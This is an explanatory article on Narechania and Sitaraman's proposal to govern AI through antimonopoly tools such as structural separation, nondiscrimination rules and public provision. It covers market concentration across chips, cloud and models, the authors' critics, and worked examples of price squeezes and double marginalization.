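# Narechania and Sitaraman's antimonopoly approach to governing artificial intelligence

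## The two papers, the four layers of AI and the idea of antimonopoly regulation

The antimonopoly approach to artificial intelligence (AI) is a proposal to govern AI partly by regulating who owns the chips, data centers and models that AI products need, and on what terms the owners let other firms use them. Two American law professors, Tejas Narechania of the University of California, Berkeley, and Ganesh Sitaraman of Vanderbilt University, proposed it in October 2023 in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that a handful of firms control the technologies beneath most AI products, and that government should apply to those firms the kinds of rules it has long applied to railroads, telephone companies and electric utilities. In 2024 they published a longer, revised version under the same title in the *Yale Law & Policy Review*.

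When the first version came out, less than a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, most legal writing on AI dealt with what AI products do, such as making biased decisions, giving false information and causing accidents. Narechania and Sitaraman looked at who sells the inputs. They argue that the market for AI products looks lively but depends on an oligopoly, a market with only a few dominant sellers. Without regulation, those sellers can overcharge customers and favor their own products. Their dominance also makes supply chains fragile and concentrates wealth and political influence. Narechania and Sitaraman think lawsuits after the fact will not be enough to prevent these harms, so they want government to set rules in advance and provide some computing and data itself. They expect such rules to help innovation, because small firms could build on the big firms' services with less fear of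 being copied or shut out. They also suspect that weak competition is partly to blame for bias and poor privacy in AI products.

Narechania and Sitaraman wanted lawmakers as well as law professors to read their argument. The same October, they condensed it into a short policy brief, *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, and Sitaraman also prepared a statement for the United States Senate.

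### One question, four layers

The argument starts from a description of the AI supply chain, which people in the industry call the "stack". Narechania and Sitaraman adapted this description from technology investors and analysts, and believed theirs was the first account in the legal literature to cover the whole stack. The stack has four layers (from bottom to top, chips, cloud computing, models and applications), and each depends on those below it.

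Narechania and Sitaraman illustrate the four layers with a request to ChatGPT for a joke about AI. ChatGPT is the application, the part the user sees. It passed the request to a model, which in 2023 was GPT-4. The model ran on Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service. Azure's machines ran on chips that the American company Nvidia designs and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures.

OpenAI makes both ChatGPT and the model behind it, but many application developers have no model of their own. Some build on another firm's closed model, as the maker of a patent-drafting tool did with GPT. Others use a model that its owner has released to everyone, as some makers of customer-service chatbots did with Meta's Llama. The maker of the patent-drafting tool depends on OpenAI, which could launch a rival tool and can also decide whether data from the tool's customers goes into the next version of GPT.

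The model layer consists of data, the models themselves, and the means of access to them. Put simply, a language model is a statistical summary of a great deal of text. In such a summary, "Jack" is more likely to be followed by "and Jill" or "of spades" than by "of rakes". OpenAI trained GPT-3, the 2020 predecessor of GPT-4, on 300 billion tokens (fragments of text, about four characters each) from web pages, Reddit posts, books and Wikipedia. Much of that text was free to download. Other data is private or expensive, and even free data often needs cleaning and labeling before use. Firms store data in loosely organized "data lakes" or more structured "data warehouses".

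Developers turn data into a model by training, a long computation that adjusts the model until its predictions are good enough. The result is a foundation model, which can support many different applications. Training is expensive, and Meta used about $25 million worth of Nvidia chips to train one early version of Llama. Fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to a particular job, costs very little by comparison.

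Developers can access someone else's model in two ways. They can download it from a model hub, such as Hugging Face, and run or alter their own copy. Or they can use an application programming interface (API) to send requests to a model that the owner keeps. Developers who rely on an API depend on the owner for price, quality and continued service.

The layer below the models is the cloud, which Narechania and Sitaraman describe as "simply hardware that exists somewhere else." It consists of warehouses full of servers, storage and cables that customers use over the internet. Cloud firms also sell finished software and programming tools, but Narechania and Sitaraman care mostly about the rental of raw processing power, storage and network capacity. AI firms need these to train models and to run trained models in response to requests, which is called inference. Inference becomes expensive when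 a model answers millions of requests a day.

Chips are the bottom layer. Most training runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first designed for images and which perform many calculations at once. Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have also designed chips for narrower AI tasks. These can be faster at those tasks but are harder to use for anything else. The chip layer has its own supply chain, in which Nvidia designs chips, TSMC manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the smallest ones. Each machine costs up to $200 million.

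The four-layer scheme is a simplification. Chip and cloud firms also serve many customers outside AI, and the scheme treats electricity only as a cost of running chips, though it could easily be a fifth layer. The scheme is useful for deciding which layer a rule should apply to. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest that if a product gives biased results because of poor training data, regulating the firms that store and process data might work better than regulating the firm whose name is on the product.

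### Monopoly, and the timing of rules

Narechania and Sitaraman define antimonopoly tools as policies against the economic, political and social harms of monopoly and oligopoly. These tools include antitrust law, which targets cartels, harmful mergers and the abuse of monopoly power, as well as utility-style regulation, public provision, industrial subsidies and customer-owned firms. The definition is broader than the one many antitrust economists would use, because it covers political influence and national security as well as prices and output.

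Much of the argument depends on two further ideas, vertical integration and natural monopoly. Vertical integration means one firm operates at two or more layers of a supply chain. Google was the clearest case in 2023, with its own chips, cloud, data, models and chatbot, and Microsoft had reached a similar position through its investment in OpenAI. A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several could. In the simplest case, a firm must spend a fixed sum F before it can sell anything, and then c for each unit. One firm that supplies the whole market of Q units spends F + cQ. Two firms that split the market spend 2F + cQ together, so the second firm adds a cost of F but no output. The larger F is relative to c, the stronger the tendency toward a single seller.

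Narechania had already applied the idea of natural monopoly to AI in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022), though others dispute that it fits. Training resembles the fixed cost F because the developer pays for it once, whatever the number of users. He added a second mechanism, in which the first product on the market learns from its users' requests and gives better answers, which attract more requests to learn from, until latecomers cannot catch up.

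The other distinction is timing. Antitrust enforcement works mostly ex post, meaning that the Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission or an injured rival sues after a firm has done harm. Ex ante rules apply before any harm has occurred, and to every firm they cover at once. Narechania and Sitaraman point out that lawsuits take years, and that by the end customers may be unable to leave the dominant firm. Each suit applies only to its defendant. A rival with good grounds to sue may hesitate because it buys its chips or cloud service from the firm it would be suing. The Supreme Court has also made some cases hard to win. Since 1993, a plaintiff who accuses a firm of selling below cost to destroy a competitor must show that the firm was likely to earn back its losses later.

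The usual objection is that AI changes too fast for rules of this kind. Narechania and Sitaraman reply that the products change quickly but the structure of the industry does not, because it follows from lasting features such as high fixed costs. They also cite the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), which holds that regulators know too little about a technology to act early on, and that by the time they know enough, the industry is strong enough to resist them. The dilemma is a fair warning about delay. But the claim that the industry's structure will last is a forecast, and a rule written around particular layers and their owners will fit only as long as both stay roughly the same.

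### NPU law and what each author brought

The ex ante rules Narechania and Sitaraman favor come mostly from the law of networks, platforms and utilities (NPU law), which developed around industries such as railroads, telephones and electricity. In these industries, large investments or the advantages of a big network tend to leave customers with one or a few sellers. Lawmakers usually let such firms stay large but regulated whom they had to serve, what they could charge and which other businesses they could own. They wanted to prevent abuse, and also to get networks built, keep service running and extend it to everyone. Legislators and regulators gave up many of these tools in the late twentieth century, and legal scholars have only recently returned to them.

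Sitaraman was one of those scholars. With Morgan Ricks, Shelley Welton and Lev Menand, he wrote a textbook on the field, *Networks, Platforms, and Utilities* (2022). In *The Public Option* (2019), he and Anne Alstott made a general case for government offering goods and services alongside private sellers, as it does with public libraries and parcel post. Also in 2019, he and two co-authors proposed a public option for AI in the *New York Times*. Sitaraman therefore brought remedies from older industries that tended toward monopoly to Narechania's theory of why machine learning does too.

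Narechania and Sitaraman connect AI to antimonopoly regulation by claiming that parts of the industry resemble utilities. They list the shared features: other businesses need the service as an input, people want it for what it lets them do rather than for its own sake, and it has high capital costs, economies of scale and network effects (it becomes more useful as more people use it). The comparison fits rented computing power best, though imperfectly. As early as 1961, the computer scientist John McCarthy suggested that computing might someday become a public utility like the telephone system. Narechania and Sitaraman want regulators to treat cloud capacity as a commodity, like electricity, but they also observe that cloud firms are moving away from a uniform product toward specialized hardware and services.

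### What changed between 2023 and 2024

The largest deletion is the 2023 paper's section on entry restrictions, the licensing rules that let a firm into a market only with the government's approval. The section gave three traditional reasons for these rules. They can ensure safety, as with airlines and nuclear plants. They can prevent waste, as when railroad companies built competing lines and then went bankrupt. They can also protect universal service, because open competition draws sellers to urban customers who are cheap to serve and away from rural customers who are costly to serve.

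Narechania and Sitaraman suggested checking certain foundation models for safety and effectiveness, much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medical systems that use AI. Cloud companies might have to verify their customers' identities, as banks do under "know your customer" rules. Applications might have to register with the model or cloud they use, so that officials could trace dangerous behavior afterward. The October 2023 brief made the same proposals.

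The 2024 article has no section on licensing. It keeps only a passing remark, also present in 2023, that licensing everyone who uses a cloud service or model could restrict use to people with training. Narechania and Sitaraman concede in a footnote that such compliance duties might raise barriers to entry. Licensing was in tension with the rest of the program because it limits entry to markets that most of the other tools try to open. The 2023 texts are the ones to cite for the pair's support of AI licensing.

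The main addition is a section on open-source models, which the earlier version had covered in a paragraph. Some scholars and companies argue that freely available models will break the oligopoly by themselves. Narechania and Sitaraman answer that models described as open vary in how open they are, and that a free model still needs chips and cloud capacity from the same few firms. A large company may also give software away to strengthen its own position, as they think Google did with its Android phone system.

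Smaller revisions in the 2024 paper affect how strongly its thesis should be read. In 2023 Narechania and Sitaraman described the drawbacks of "an AI oligopoly"; in 2024 they changed this to "an unregulated AI oligopoly", which allows for an oligopoly that remains in place under public rules. They also now call ex ante regulation an essential complement to case-by-case antitrust enforcement, rather than superior to it. In a new footnote, they say that ex ante rules make sense only where their benefits exceed their costs, including the risk that a rule fails to achieve its aim or keeps new firms out. The discussion of inequality omits job losses from AI, which would occur with or without concentration, and covers only the concentration of profits within and between countries.

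In both versions, Narechania and Sitaraman do not offer a complete plan for governing AI, rank its dangers, or promise that more competition would cure bias or discrimination. They also do not say which legal route is best. Courts might extend some of the old duties through the common law (law that judges develop case by case), agencies might write rules under powers they already have, or Congress might pass a statute.

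## How concentrated the layers are and what harm may follow

The case for regulating AI like a utility depends on showing that a few firms control important parts of the stack and will keep that control, and that their control does harm. The evidence for both claims is much stronger for chips and cloud computing than for models.

### Market shares then and now

Narechania and Sitaraman used figures from about 2021 to 2023. Analysts' estimates of Nvidia's share of sales of GPUs used for AI ranged from 80 to 95 percent. TSMC had 58.5 percent of contract chip manufacturing in 2022, and Samsung, the only other company making similarly small and powerful chips, had 15.8 percent. ASML had a monopoly in the most advanced lithography, which uses light to print circuits onto silicon. In cloud computing, Amazon Web Services (AWS) had more than 30 percent, Microsoft's Azure had close to 20 percent,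 and Google had less. Narechania and Sitaraman gave no market shares for models and instead based their argument on the cost of building one.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, gives figures as of July 2026 and measures concentration in most of the layers with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. A market with one seller scores 100² = 10,000, and a market with four equal sellers scores 4 × 25² = 2,500. Because shares are squared, one firm with 40 percent adds as much to the index as four firms with 20 percent each.

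The three largest cloud companies together hold 63 percent of their market. If AWS has about 30 percent, Azure 20 and Google 13, the index comes to 900 + 400 + 169 = 1,469. Akimitsu's more exact figure is 1,410, the score of a market with about seven equal firms. That figure leaves out the squared shares of the smallest sellers, but including them would probably change little, since ten firms with 3.7 percent each would add only 137 points.

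In 2023 the American antitrust agencies lowered their threshold for a highly concentrated market from an index of 2,500 to 1,800, and the cloud "oligopoly" is still below it. But the agencies use this threshold to screen mergers, and the index doesn't measure how easily customers can leave. It is also based on revenue from all cloud customers, which may be a poor guide to who owns the specialized computing power that AI needs.

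| Layer or input | Narechania and Sitaraman, about 2021–2023 | Akimitsu, July 2026 | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | no share given | largest provider 19% of usage | about 1,150 |
| Cloud | AWS over 30%, Azure near 20% | three largest 63% | 1,410 |
| AI chips (design) | Nvidia 80–95% | one firm 86% | not available |
| Fast memory for AI chips | no share given | largest of three firms 57% | 4,174 |
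| Chip manufacturing | TSMC 58.5% | Taiwan 92% of the most advanced chips | not available |
| Advanced packaging (joining chips and memory) | no share given | TSMC 90% | 8,100 |
| Most advanced lithography | ASML alone | ASML alone | about 10,000 |
| Gallium, a metal used in chips | not covered | China 99% | 9,804 |

Concentration is low in the layers nearest the user and very high among the physical inputs, and Akimitsu concludes that the public debate has focused on the least concentrated layer. This pattern supports what Narechania and Sitaraman wrote about chips. American law is limited in what it can do about it, because ASML, TSMC and China's gallium refiners are all abroad and an American court cannot create a second lithography company.

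The figure for models is the least reliable in the table. It comes from OpenRouter, a service through which developers send requests to many companies' models, and those developers presumably find it easiest to switch. The figure leaves out people who use ChatGPT directly. Another measure, which counts the frontier models each organization releases, gives an even lower index of about 490, but it doesn't account for how many customers each model has. Grouping the same organizations by country raises the index to more than 5,000, since almost all of them are American or Chinese.

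### Why concentration might last

Narechania and Sitaraman expect the cloud to stay concentrated because data centers are extremely expensive and customers find it hard to leave. A customer who changes clouds may have to rewrite software and hire people who know the new system, and some providers charge "egress fees" for taking data out. Some businesses have said a 20 percent discount would not make them move. Popular clouds also become more useful over time, as developers learn their tools and write programs for them. The British communications regulator Ofcom found in 2023 that this market was not working well.

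For models, the barriers are the cost of training and the supply of good data. Websites such as Reddit have begun to charge for text that AI companies once took for free. Some firms buy data that others cannot get. Google, for example, bought the fitness-tracker company Fitbit for $2.1 billion, partly for its health data. Narechania and Sitaraman also point to data-network effects, their name for the loop between users and quality that Narechania described in 2022. They expect these effects to be strongest in systems that keep learning from use. They predict that in some fields, perhaps many, only one or a few foundation models will emerge for each broad type of use, such as text or images.

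Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra, who studied the same question in a 2023 working paper for the Brookings Institution, also expect concentration. According to Akimitsu's summary of their 2025 article, large developers gain from economies of scale and scope in computing, data and talent, which push the market toward a few firms.

### Whether AI is a natural monopoly

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, accept that training a model is expensive and answering a question is cheap, but they argue that the cost of training should be compared with the size of the market. Training GPT-4 cost about $100 million, and training GPT-5 may have cost $1 billion. Answering users' requests may cost OpenAI about $5 billion a year, and its expected revenue for 2025 was more than $13 billion.

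In the simple cost formula for natural monopoly, these figures give a fixed cost F of $1 billion and running costs of $5 billion. One firm would serve the whole market for $6 billion, while two would spend $7 billion between them, so the market is still a natural monopoly by the strict definition. But competition adds only a sixth to the total cost, and customers may gladly pay that for a choice of products, since some prefer Claude's manner or the code it writes and others prefer ChatGPT.

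Goldstein and Salib also argue that followers pay less than pioneers. They cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the cost of training a model to a given level of performance halves every eight months. Each further gain also takes a disproportionate increase in computing, so a slightly weaker model can be far cheaper. Their main example is V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in late 2024. It was much better than GPT-4, and its training run cost just over $5 million.

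The example supports a slower fall in costs than Goldstein and Salib claim. They argue that a model as good as today's best will be cheap to train in six months, but if costs halve every eight months, a copy made after six months still costs about 60 percent of the original. V3 came about 21 months after GPT-4, by which time the trend alone would have cut the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 to roughly $16 million. DeepSeek's figure also leaves out the research that made its cheap training possible. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure leaves out research too, and that others can now copy DeepSeek's methods without repeating that research.

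Goldstein and Salib also think data-network effects have become much less important. Since late 2024, developers have made much of their progress through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct ones. This depends more on good problems and simulated environments than on records of users' conversations. Too much training on what users like can make a model worse, as OpenAI found in 2025 when a version of GPT-4o began to flatter people. Goldstein and Salib accept that usage data could matter again, for example if a model had to learn an electrician's job by directing a person on site.

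The industry's recent history supports their view. OpenAI and Anthropic overtook Google, which in 2017 looked like the obvious future monopolist because it had the money, the computers and the newly invented transformer, the design behind modern language models. The lead has changed several times since.

Goldstein and Salib's argument that AI is not a natural monopoly does not rule out an oligopoly, and they themselves count roughly four firms at the frontier. They do not analyze vertical integration, and they agree that the chip and cloud markets look substantially more concentrated than the model market. Their essay is therefore a strong reply to Narechania and Sitaraman's prediction about models, but it barely addresses the rest of the case.

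### DeepSeek and open models

In *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence*, Sitaraman responded to DeepSeek in early 2025. He accepted that a small Chinese firm had matched or beaten the American giants with a fraction of their resources. He thought this showed that innovation comes from competition, which regulation can protect, while some others took it as a reason to free American companies from regulation so that they could keep up. He now called the model layer "more competitive", though he said even its newer firms were "well-resourced juggernauts". He still described parts of the chip layer as monopolies and the cloud as an oligopoly. This thesis is narrower than the 2024 article's and fits the evidence better.

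DeepSeek's model was also open-weight, so anyone could download and run it. Goldstein and Salib put the gap between the best closed models and the best open ones at about six months. In late 2026 the leading open-weight models, which are Chinese, still trailed by some months. Akimitsu reports that Chinese open-weight models handled about 66 percent of activity on OpenRouter in July 2026.

Narechania and Sitaraman had already argued in their 2024 article that open models would not break the oligopoly, because many are only partly open, all need chips and clouds, and large firms can give software away for their own benefit. Meta's license for Llama 3.1, for example, requires the company's approval for any product with more than 700 million users. Meta also released PyTorch, a toolkit for building AI systems, and can now easily adopt what outside researchers make with it. Narechania and Sitaraman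 added that the firms that control chips and clouds could favor their own models or bundle them with other products, and open models "may quickly fall behind".

Narechania and Sitaraman's prediction that open models would fall behind is the only one that has held up poorly so far. They based it partly on the web browser Firefox, which now trails browsers from Google, Apple and Microsoft, and on Linux, which never displaced Windows on personal computers. Linux is an odd choice, since it became the standard operating system on cloud servers. Their point about concentration in chips and cloud computing is the hardest to rebut, since even DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia's chips.

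### Harms on record and harms foreseen

Narechania and Sitaraman list many harms, some that have happened and some that they expect. Most of the recorded cases come from chips and cloud computing, and several predate ChatGPT.

On prices, Narechania and Sitaraman cite AWS's profit margins of about 30 percent and an estimate by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that the fifty largest public software companies could add about $100 billion to their combined market value by running their own computers. Young companies rent computing because they cannot afford data centers, and keep renting after they have grown because moving is so difficult. This is decent evidence of lock-in but weaker evidence of monopoly pricing, since a 30 percent margin can have other causes and the cost of computing has fallen over time.

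Suppliers have also reportedly favored some customers over others. During the chip shortage of 2021, TSMC gave Apple's orders priority over orders for PC and networking chips. An industry website reported in 2023 that Nvidia preferred not to give large allocations of scarce chips to companies trying to compete with it. That same year Microsoft, which licenses its search data to smaller search engines, threatened to cut off those that used the data to train their own AI.

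In the clearest case of copying, AWS drew on MongoDB's open-source work to build DocumentDB, a rival database it launched in 2019. Other firms have made similar complaints about AWS.

The harms at the model layer are mostly predictions. A model company with its own application could charge start-ups more for using its model than it charges itself, give them new versions later, copy their best features or cut them off. Investors who expected this might refuse to fund such start-ups. Venture capitalists call the area around a dominant firm the "kill zone". Economists have modeled how a kill zone could arise, but their work cannot establish how common kill zones are in AI. A dominant firm might also buy promising rivals while they are small. On this point, Narechania and Sitaraman rely on studies of technology companies in general. They say it is not obvious that even ASML, the purest monopolist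 in the stack, has abused its position.

So far, though, prices for models have fallen. Goldstein and Salib note that OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens for o3 and only $1.25 for the better GPT-5, which followed in August 2025. They add that some market power may be useful. The economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize, found that innovation is greatest when firms face enough competition to need new ideas but can still profit from them. A market with a few leaders and low-priced imitators close behind might be near that point. But frontier companies were still losing money when Goldstein and Salib wrote, so low prices now are a poor guide to prices once competition eases.

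The security argument is about losing supply. A war over Taiwan or a disaster there could stop most production of advanced chips, and a failure at one cloud company could disable many applications at once. Akimitsu explains why price matters less for the most concentrated inputs. If an input makes up a share θ of a product's cost, a 1 percent rise in its price raises that cost by about θ percent. Gallium is a negligible part of a chip's cost, so doubling its price would hardly matter, but chips that need it cannot be made if the supply stops. China began to require export licenses for gallium in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024. Rules for private monopolists would not have prevented these restrictions, because a government imposed them.

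Narechania and Sitaraman's arguments about inequality and democracy are more general. They expect a concentrated industry to enrich a small number of executives, shareholders and countries. They also fear that a few models will shape what people read, and they cite research, not about AI, showing that large companies and rich people have outsized political influence. Goldstein and Salib imagine an opposite outcome in which four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year but compete so hard that they keep only 1 percent as profit, so most of the gains go to others. They admit that a monopolist elsewhere in the supply chain could capture those gains instead. The chip layer is the place to look for such a monopolist.

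### Whether power in one layer spreads to the next

Many of the predicted harms depend on a firm being able to use its power in one layer to gain power in another. Economists who doubt this have a standard argument. Suppose customers will pay $100 for an application that costs $60 to make, apart from cloud service. A cloud monopolist can already charge the developer $40. If it took over the application business at the same cost, it would still earn $40, so it has no reason to drive the developer out. Narechania and Sitaraman mention this argument in a footnote and reply that there are exceptions, such as when a platform owner holds up an application until its maker pays more.

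Barnett (2026), in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, makes a broader criticism of competition regulators who have investigated AI partnerships. He compares them to the police in the film *Minority Report*, who arrest people for crimes not yet committed. In his view, antitrust scholars accept the theory of "monopoly leverage" only in particular circumstances, and otherwise regard selling products together as harmless or even helpful. He sees the deals between large technology companies and model developers, above all Microsoft's with OpenAI, as a sensible division of labor in which the large companies supply money and computers and the developers supply expertise. He argues that most developers deal with several large companies, so no single company can easily shut them out, and that the money helps new firms enter the market.

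Barnett also points to dominant technology firms that fell quickly, such as Nokia and BlackBerry after the iPhone appeared. He cites the large sums that investors have put into new AI companies, including nearly $99 billion for independent model developers, as a sign that the need for capital does not keep firms out. But that figure could equally support the opposite conclusion, because his table of leading independent developers has only eight names and a market that takes billions of dollars to enter is closed to most firms.

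Barnett's own account of the American government's case against Microsoft contains one of the exceptions to the standard argument. The government claimed that Microsoft had obstructed the web browser Netscape because Netscape might one day have threatened Windows. A cloud company could have the same motive if a model developer looked likely to become a rival in cloud computing. The risk to developers then depends largely on how freely they can move between suppliers. Barnett relies on contracts that let them use several clouds. Narechania and Sitaraman rely on the cost of moving and the shortage of chips, which can prevent a developer from leaving even when its contract is non-exclusive.

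They also disagree about what counts as harm. Barnett applies the consumer welfare standard, under which American courts look for evidence of harm to consumers, such as higher prices or worse products. That standard mostly excludes fragile supply chains and political influence, which are a large part of Narechania and Sitaraman's case.

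## Separating the layers and requiring equal treatment

### Lawsuits afterward or rules beforehand

Barnett objects to acting against AI companies before they have done harm. Narechania and Sitaraman think lawsuits brought after the harm will come too late, and will often fail because the Supreme Court has narrowed the doctrines a plaintiff would need.

Suppose a cloud company wants to drive out a rival to its own AI application. It could price its application below cost until the rival closes. Under *Brooke Group* (1993), a rival that sued would have to prove that the company could earn back its losses, even if nobody disputed that the price was below cost. The company could instead raise the price it charges the rival for computing. In *linkLine* (2009), rival internet providers complained that AT&T charged them so much for wholesale access to its lines, and its own customers so little,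 that they could not compete. The Court rejected the claim because AT&T had no antitrust duty to sell to them at all, and therefore no duty to set prices that left them a profit.

The company could also refuse to sell. Lower courts have sometimes ordered a monopolist to share an "essential facility" that rivals cannot feasibly duplicate. In *Trinko* (2004), a case about Verizon's duty to help rival telephone companies use its network, the Supreme Court neither accepted nor rejected that doctrine, but warned that forced sharing may weaken the incentive to invest. It also gave weight to regulators' existing oversight of Verizon's dealings with rivals. New rules for AI could therefore give courts a reason to dismiss antitrust suits, unless Congress preserved them. This is a difficulty for Narechania and Sitaraman, who present regulation and antitrust as complements.

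Plaintiffs can still win some refusal cases. In *Monopolization in Generative AI Market*, Slawson starts with *Aspen Skiing* (1985), in which the owner of three of a resort's four ski areas ended a joint pass with the fourth and lost in court. Later judges have read that case narrowly. In *FTC v. Facebook*, the court looked for an earlier, profitable relationship, a product that the defendant still sold to others, and a sacrifice of profit with no conceivable purpose except to harm competition. Slawson imagines that Microsoft comes to dominate the cloud. Microsoft would lose in court if it cut off every AI developer except OpenAI while it had capacity to spare. But if it moved the computing to its own AI division, it could probably win even if that division's models barely improved, because improving them is a conceivable purpose.

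Narechania and Sitaraman also trust agencies more than courts, because agencies have more technical expertise, consult the public and can revise their rules. But this flexibility also makes the rules easy to repeal. In 2015 the Federal Communications Commission adopted net neutrality rules, which barred broadband companies from blocking or slowing lawful content. It repealed them in 2017 and adopted them again in 2024. In 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the legal basis for the latest version, as Ramzanali recounts in *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025). A start-up that relied on a similar rule for AI could lose its protection after an election.

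Supporters of "permissionless innovation", such as the policy analyst Adam Thierer, would let companies experiment and deal with harms as they appear. Recent shifts in market share among model developers give this view some support. In *AI Neutrality*, Ramzanali and Rajan (2026) cite estimates by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that OpenAI's share of business spending on model access fell from half at the end of 2023 to 27 percent in 2025, when Anthropic had 40 percent, Google 21 and Meta 8. A rule aimed at OpenAI in 2023 would have had the wrong target by 2025. But the market was still concentrated. The 2025 shares give an HHI of about 2,830, far above the figure from OpenRouter. Ramzanali and Rajan warn of a "serial monopoly", in which each leading developer can harm application makers while it leads.

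Narechania and Sitaraman argue against waiting to regulate, citing the Collingridge dilemma and the early internet, where rules kept network owners from controlling the applications that ran on their networks. They acknowledge that such a rule can misfire or keep new firms out. That concern matters less for the cloud, where the same three companies have led for years, than for AI models.

### The railroad precedent and the line above the cloud

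Structural separation bars a company from certain lines of business. In the Hepburn Act of 1906, Congress prohibited railroads from carrying goods they had an interest in, except timber. A railroad that owned coal mines could otherwise have given its own coal better service than its competitors'. In his talk *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*, Ramzanali compares the cloud to railroads and chips to the coal they carried. He says railroads had 90 percent of the coal market around 1900, though that is plausible only for anthracite, the hard coal of eastern Pennsylvania.

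Narechania and Sitaraman favor separation partly because it is easy to enforce. Officials have to find out which businesses a company owns, but not judge how it behaves. But under the Hepburn Act, railroads could keep their mines through shareholdings, because the Supreme Court held in 1909 that owning shares in a mining company did not count as an interest in its coal. A law for AI would face the same difficulty, because cloud companies often hold minority stakes in model developers or share their revenue. Alphabet, for example, owned about 14 percent of Anthropic in early 2025.

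The main proposal is to separate the cloud from the layers above it. Amazon, Microsoft and Google could rent out computing but not own businesses that make models and applications. Narechania and Sitaraman expect that cloud companies would then treat customers more evenly, because they would have no application of their own to favor, and would put more effort into improving the cloud.

Ramzanali has drafted legislation along these lines. It groups rented hardware with the programming platforms built directly on it, which are hard to tell apart from the hardware, and separates both from AI models, AI applications and other finished software. The divided companies could not share staff or directors. Ramzanali argues that shareholders might gain, because some customers now avoid buying cloud services from a competitor.

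His draft exempts private clouds, such as the data centers Meta builds for its own use. Without this exemption, the law would cover every company with a server room. But Google could use the exemption to avoid the law by keeping all its computers for its own models instead of renting them to outsiders, and the cloud market would lose a large seller.

Narechania and Sitaraman do not call for separating chips from the cloud, at least for now. They think a company may do better work if it designs chips and data centers together, and they leave regulators to decide whether it does. In the meantime, they would rely on milder rules and a public cloud. Caution is also sensible because the cloud companies' own chips are among the few alternatives to Nvidia's.

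### Equal treatment, posted prices and rate regulation

A nondiscrimination rule lets a company keep both businesses but requires it to treat rivals as it treats itself. Such rules usually include a duty to serve everyone who asks, with limited exceptions. They also cover price, since a company could otherwise offer access at a price nobody can pay. Railroads and telephone companies had to file their prices, called tariffs, and charge every customer the published rate. In some industries, regulators set the rate themselves, at a level meant to prevent monopoly pricing while still giving investors a reasonable return.

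Narechania and Sitaraman see a use for equal-treatment duties in chips (while they are scarce), the cloud, data storage and models. They would combine these duties with separation, because an independent cloud company could still favor some customers over others. They call equal treatment potentially "second-best" as a substitute for separation. To enforce it, officials would have to audit prices and service, or wait for complaints from customers who depend on the company they would be reporting.

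Ramzanali and Rajan want an equal-treatment rule for model providers, and their main example is Windsurf, a start-up whose coding tool relied on Anthropic's Claude. In May 2025 the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf. Within a month, Anthropic gave Windsurf five days' notice that it would cut off direct access to some Claude models. Anthropic said it was reserving capacity for lasting partnerships, and its co-founder Jared Kaplan said "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI." Anthropic also sold a competing tool, Claude Code. OpenAI's purchase later fell through.

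An antitrust suit over Anthropic's treatment of Windsurf would probably have failed. Anthropic's market share was small for a monopolist, and its concern about capacity was a conceivable business reason. Ramzanali and Rajan would prohibit unreasonable differences in access, price, speed or quality between "similarly situated" customers. Providers could still sell different tiers of service, and could refuse criminals, hostile states and people who misuse the models. Ramzanali and Rajan say their rule would have protected Windsurf. But Anthropic could have argued that a customer about to join its chief competitor is not similarly situated to the others, so the outcome would depend on how regulators interpret "similarly situated".

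### A price squeeze in numbers

An invented example shows what each rule would change. A cloud company spends $6 on the computing needed to serve one customer of an AI application, and it sells the same computing to rival application makers for $10. Every application has another $3 of costs per customer and sells for $12. The cloud company earns 12 − 6 − 3 = $3 per customer on its own application, while a rival loses $1 per customer (12 − 10 − 3 = −1).

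This is a price squeeze, and the rival would be unlikely to win in court. The cloud company's price of $12 is above its full cost of $9, so it is not selling below cost. After *linkLine*, it also has no duty to set a wholesale price that leaves the rival a profit.

| Rule | Rival's application | Cloud company's application, if it pays the wholesale price | Cloud and its application together |
|---|---|---|---|
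| None | −$1 | no internal price | $3 |
| Separation, computing still at $10 | −$1 | −$1, now a separate company | no longer one company |
| Equal prices at $10 | −$1 | −$1 | $3 |
| Price cap of $7 | $2 | $2 | $3 |

Under separation, the cloud company's former application would also lose $1. The cloud company would have no reason to want this, because it would have nobody to sell to if applications could not survive. Unless applications could charge more than $12, the cloud company would have to lower its price to $9 or less. But it could still charge $9 and leave application makers with no profit, because separation removes its motive for the squeeze but not its market power.

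Equal prices alone might change only the company's internal accounts. Its own application would pay $10 for computing and record a loss of $1, but its parent would make $4 on that sale, so the company as a whole would still earn $3. The rival would still lose $1. To prevent this, a regulator could require the company to price its application high enough to cover the wholesale charge and its other costs, which here means at least $13.

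A cap of $7 lets the rival earn $2. But the regulator has to know the true cost of computing, and if the $6 leaves out the cost of building data centers, a $7 cap could discourage companies from building more. The cap also gives the cloud company a new reason to serve the rival poorly. The company earns $3 from a customer it serves itself and only $1 from a customer the rival serves, so it gains $2 whenever poor service drives a customer from the rival to itself. A price cap therefore needs either separation or a rule on quality alongside it.

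### What separation might cost

Separation can raise prices when both companies have market power. Suppose the costs are the same as before, but only one application is on sale and 17 − P customers buy it at a price of P dollars. A single company that owned both the cloud and the application would maximize its profit by charging $13, selling to 4 customers and making $16. If the two separate, the cloud company maximizes its profit by charging $10 for computing. This brings the application maker's costs to $13 per customer, and its most profitable price is $15. Only 2 customers buy, and the two companies make a combined profit of $12. Economists call this problem double marginalization. Each company adds its own markup and ignores the sales the other loses as a result.

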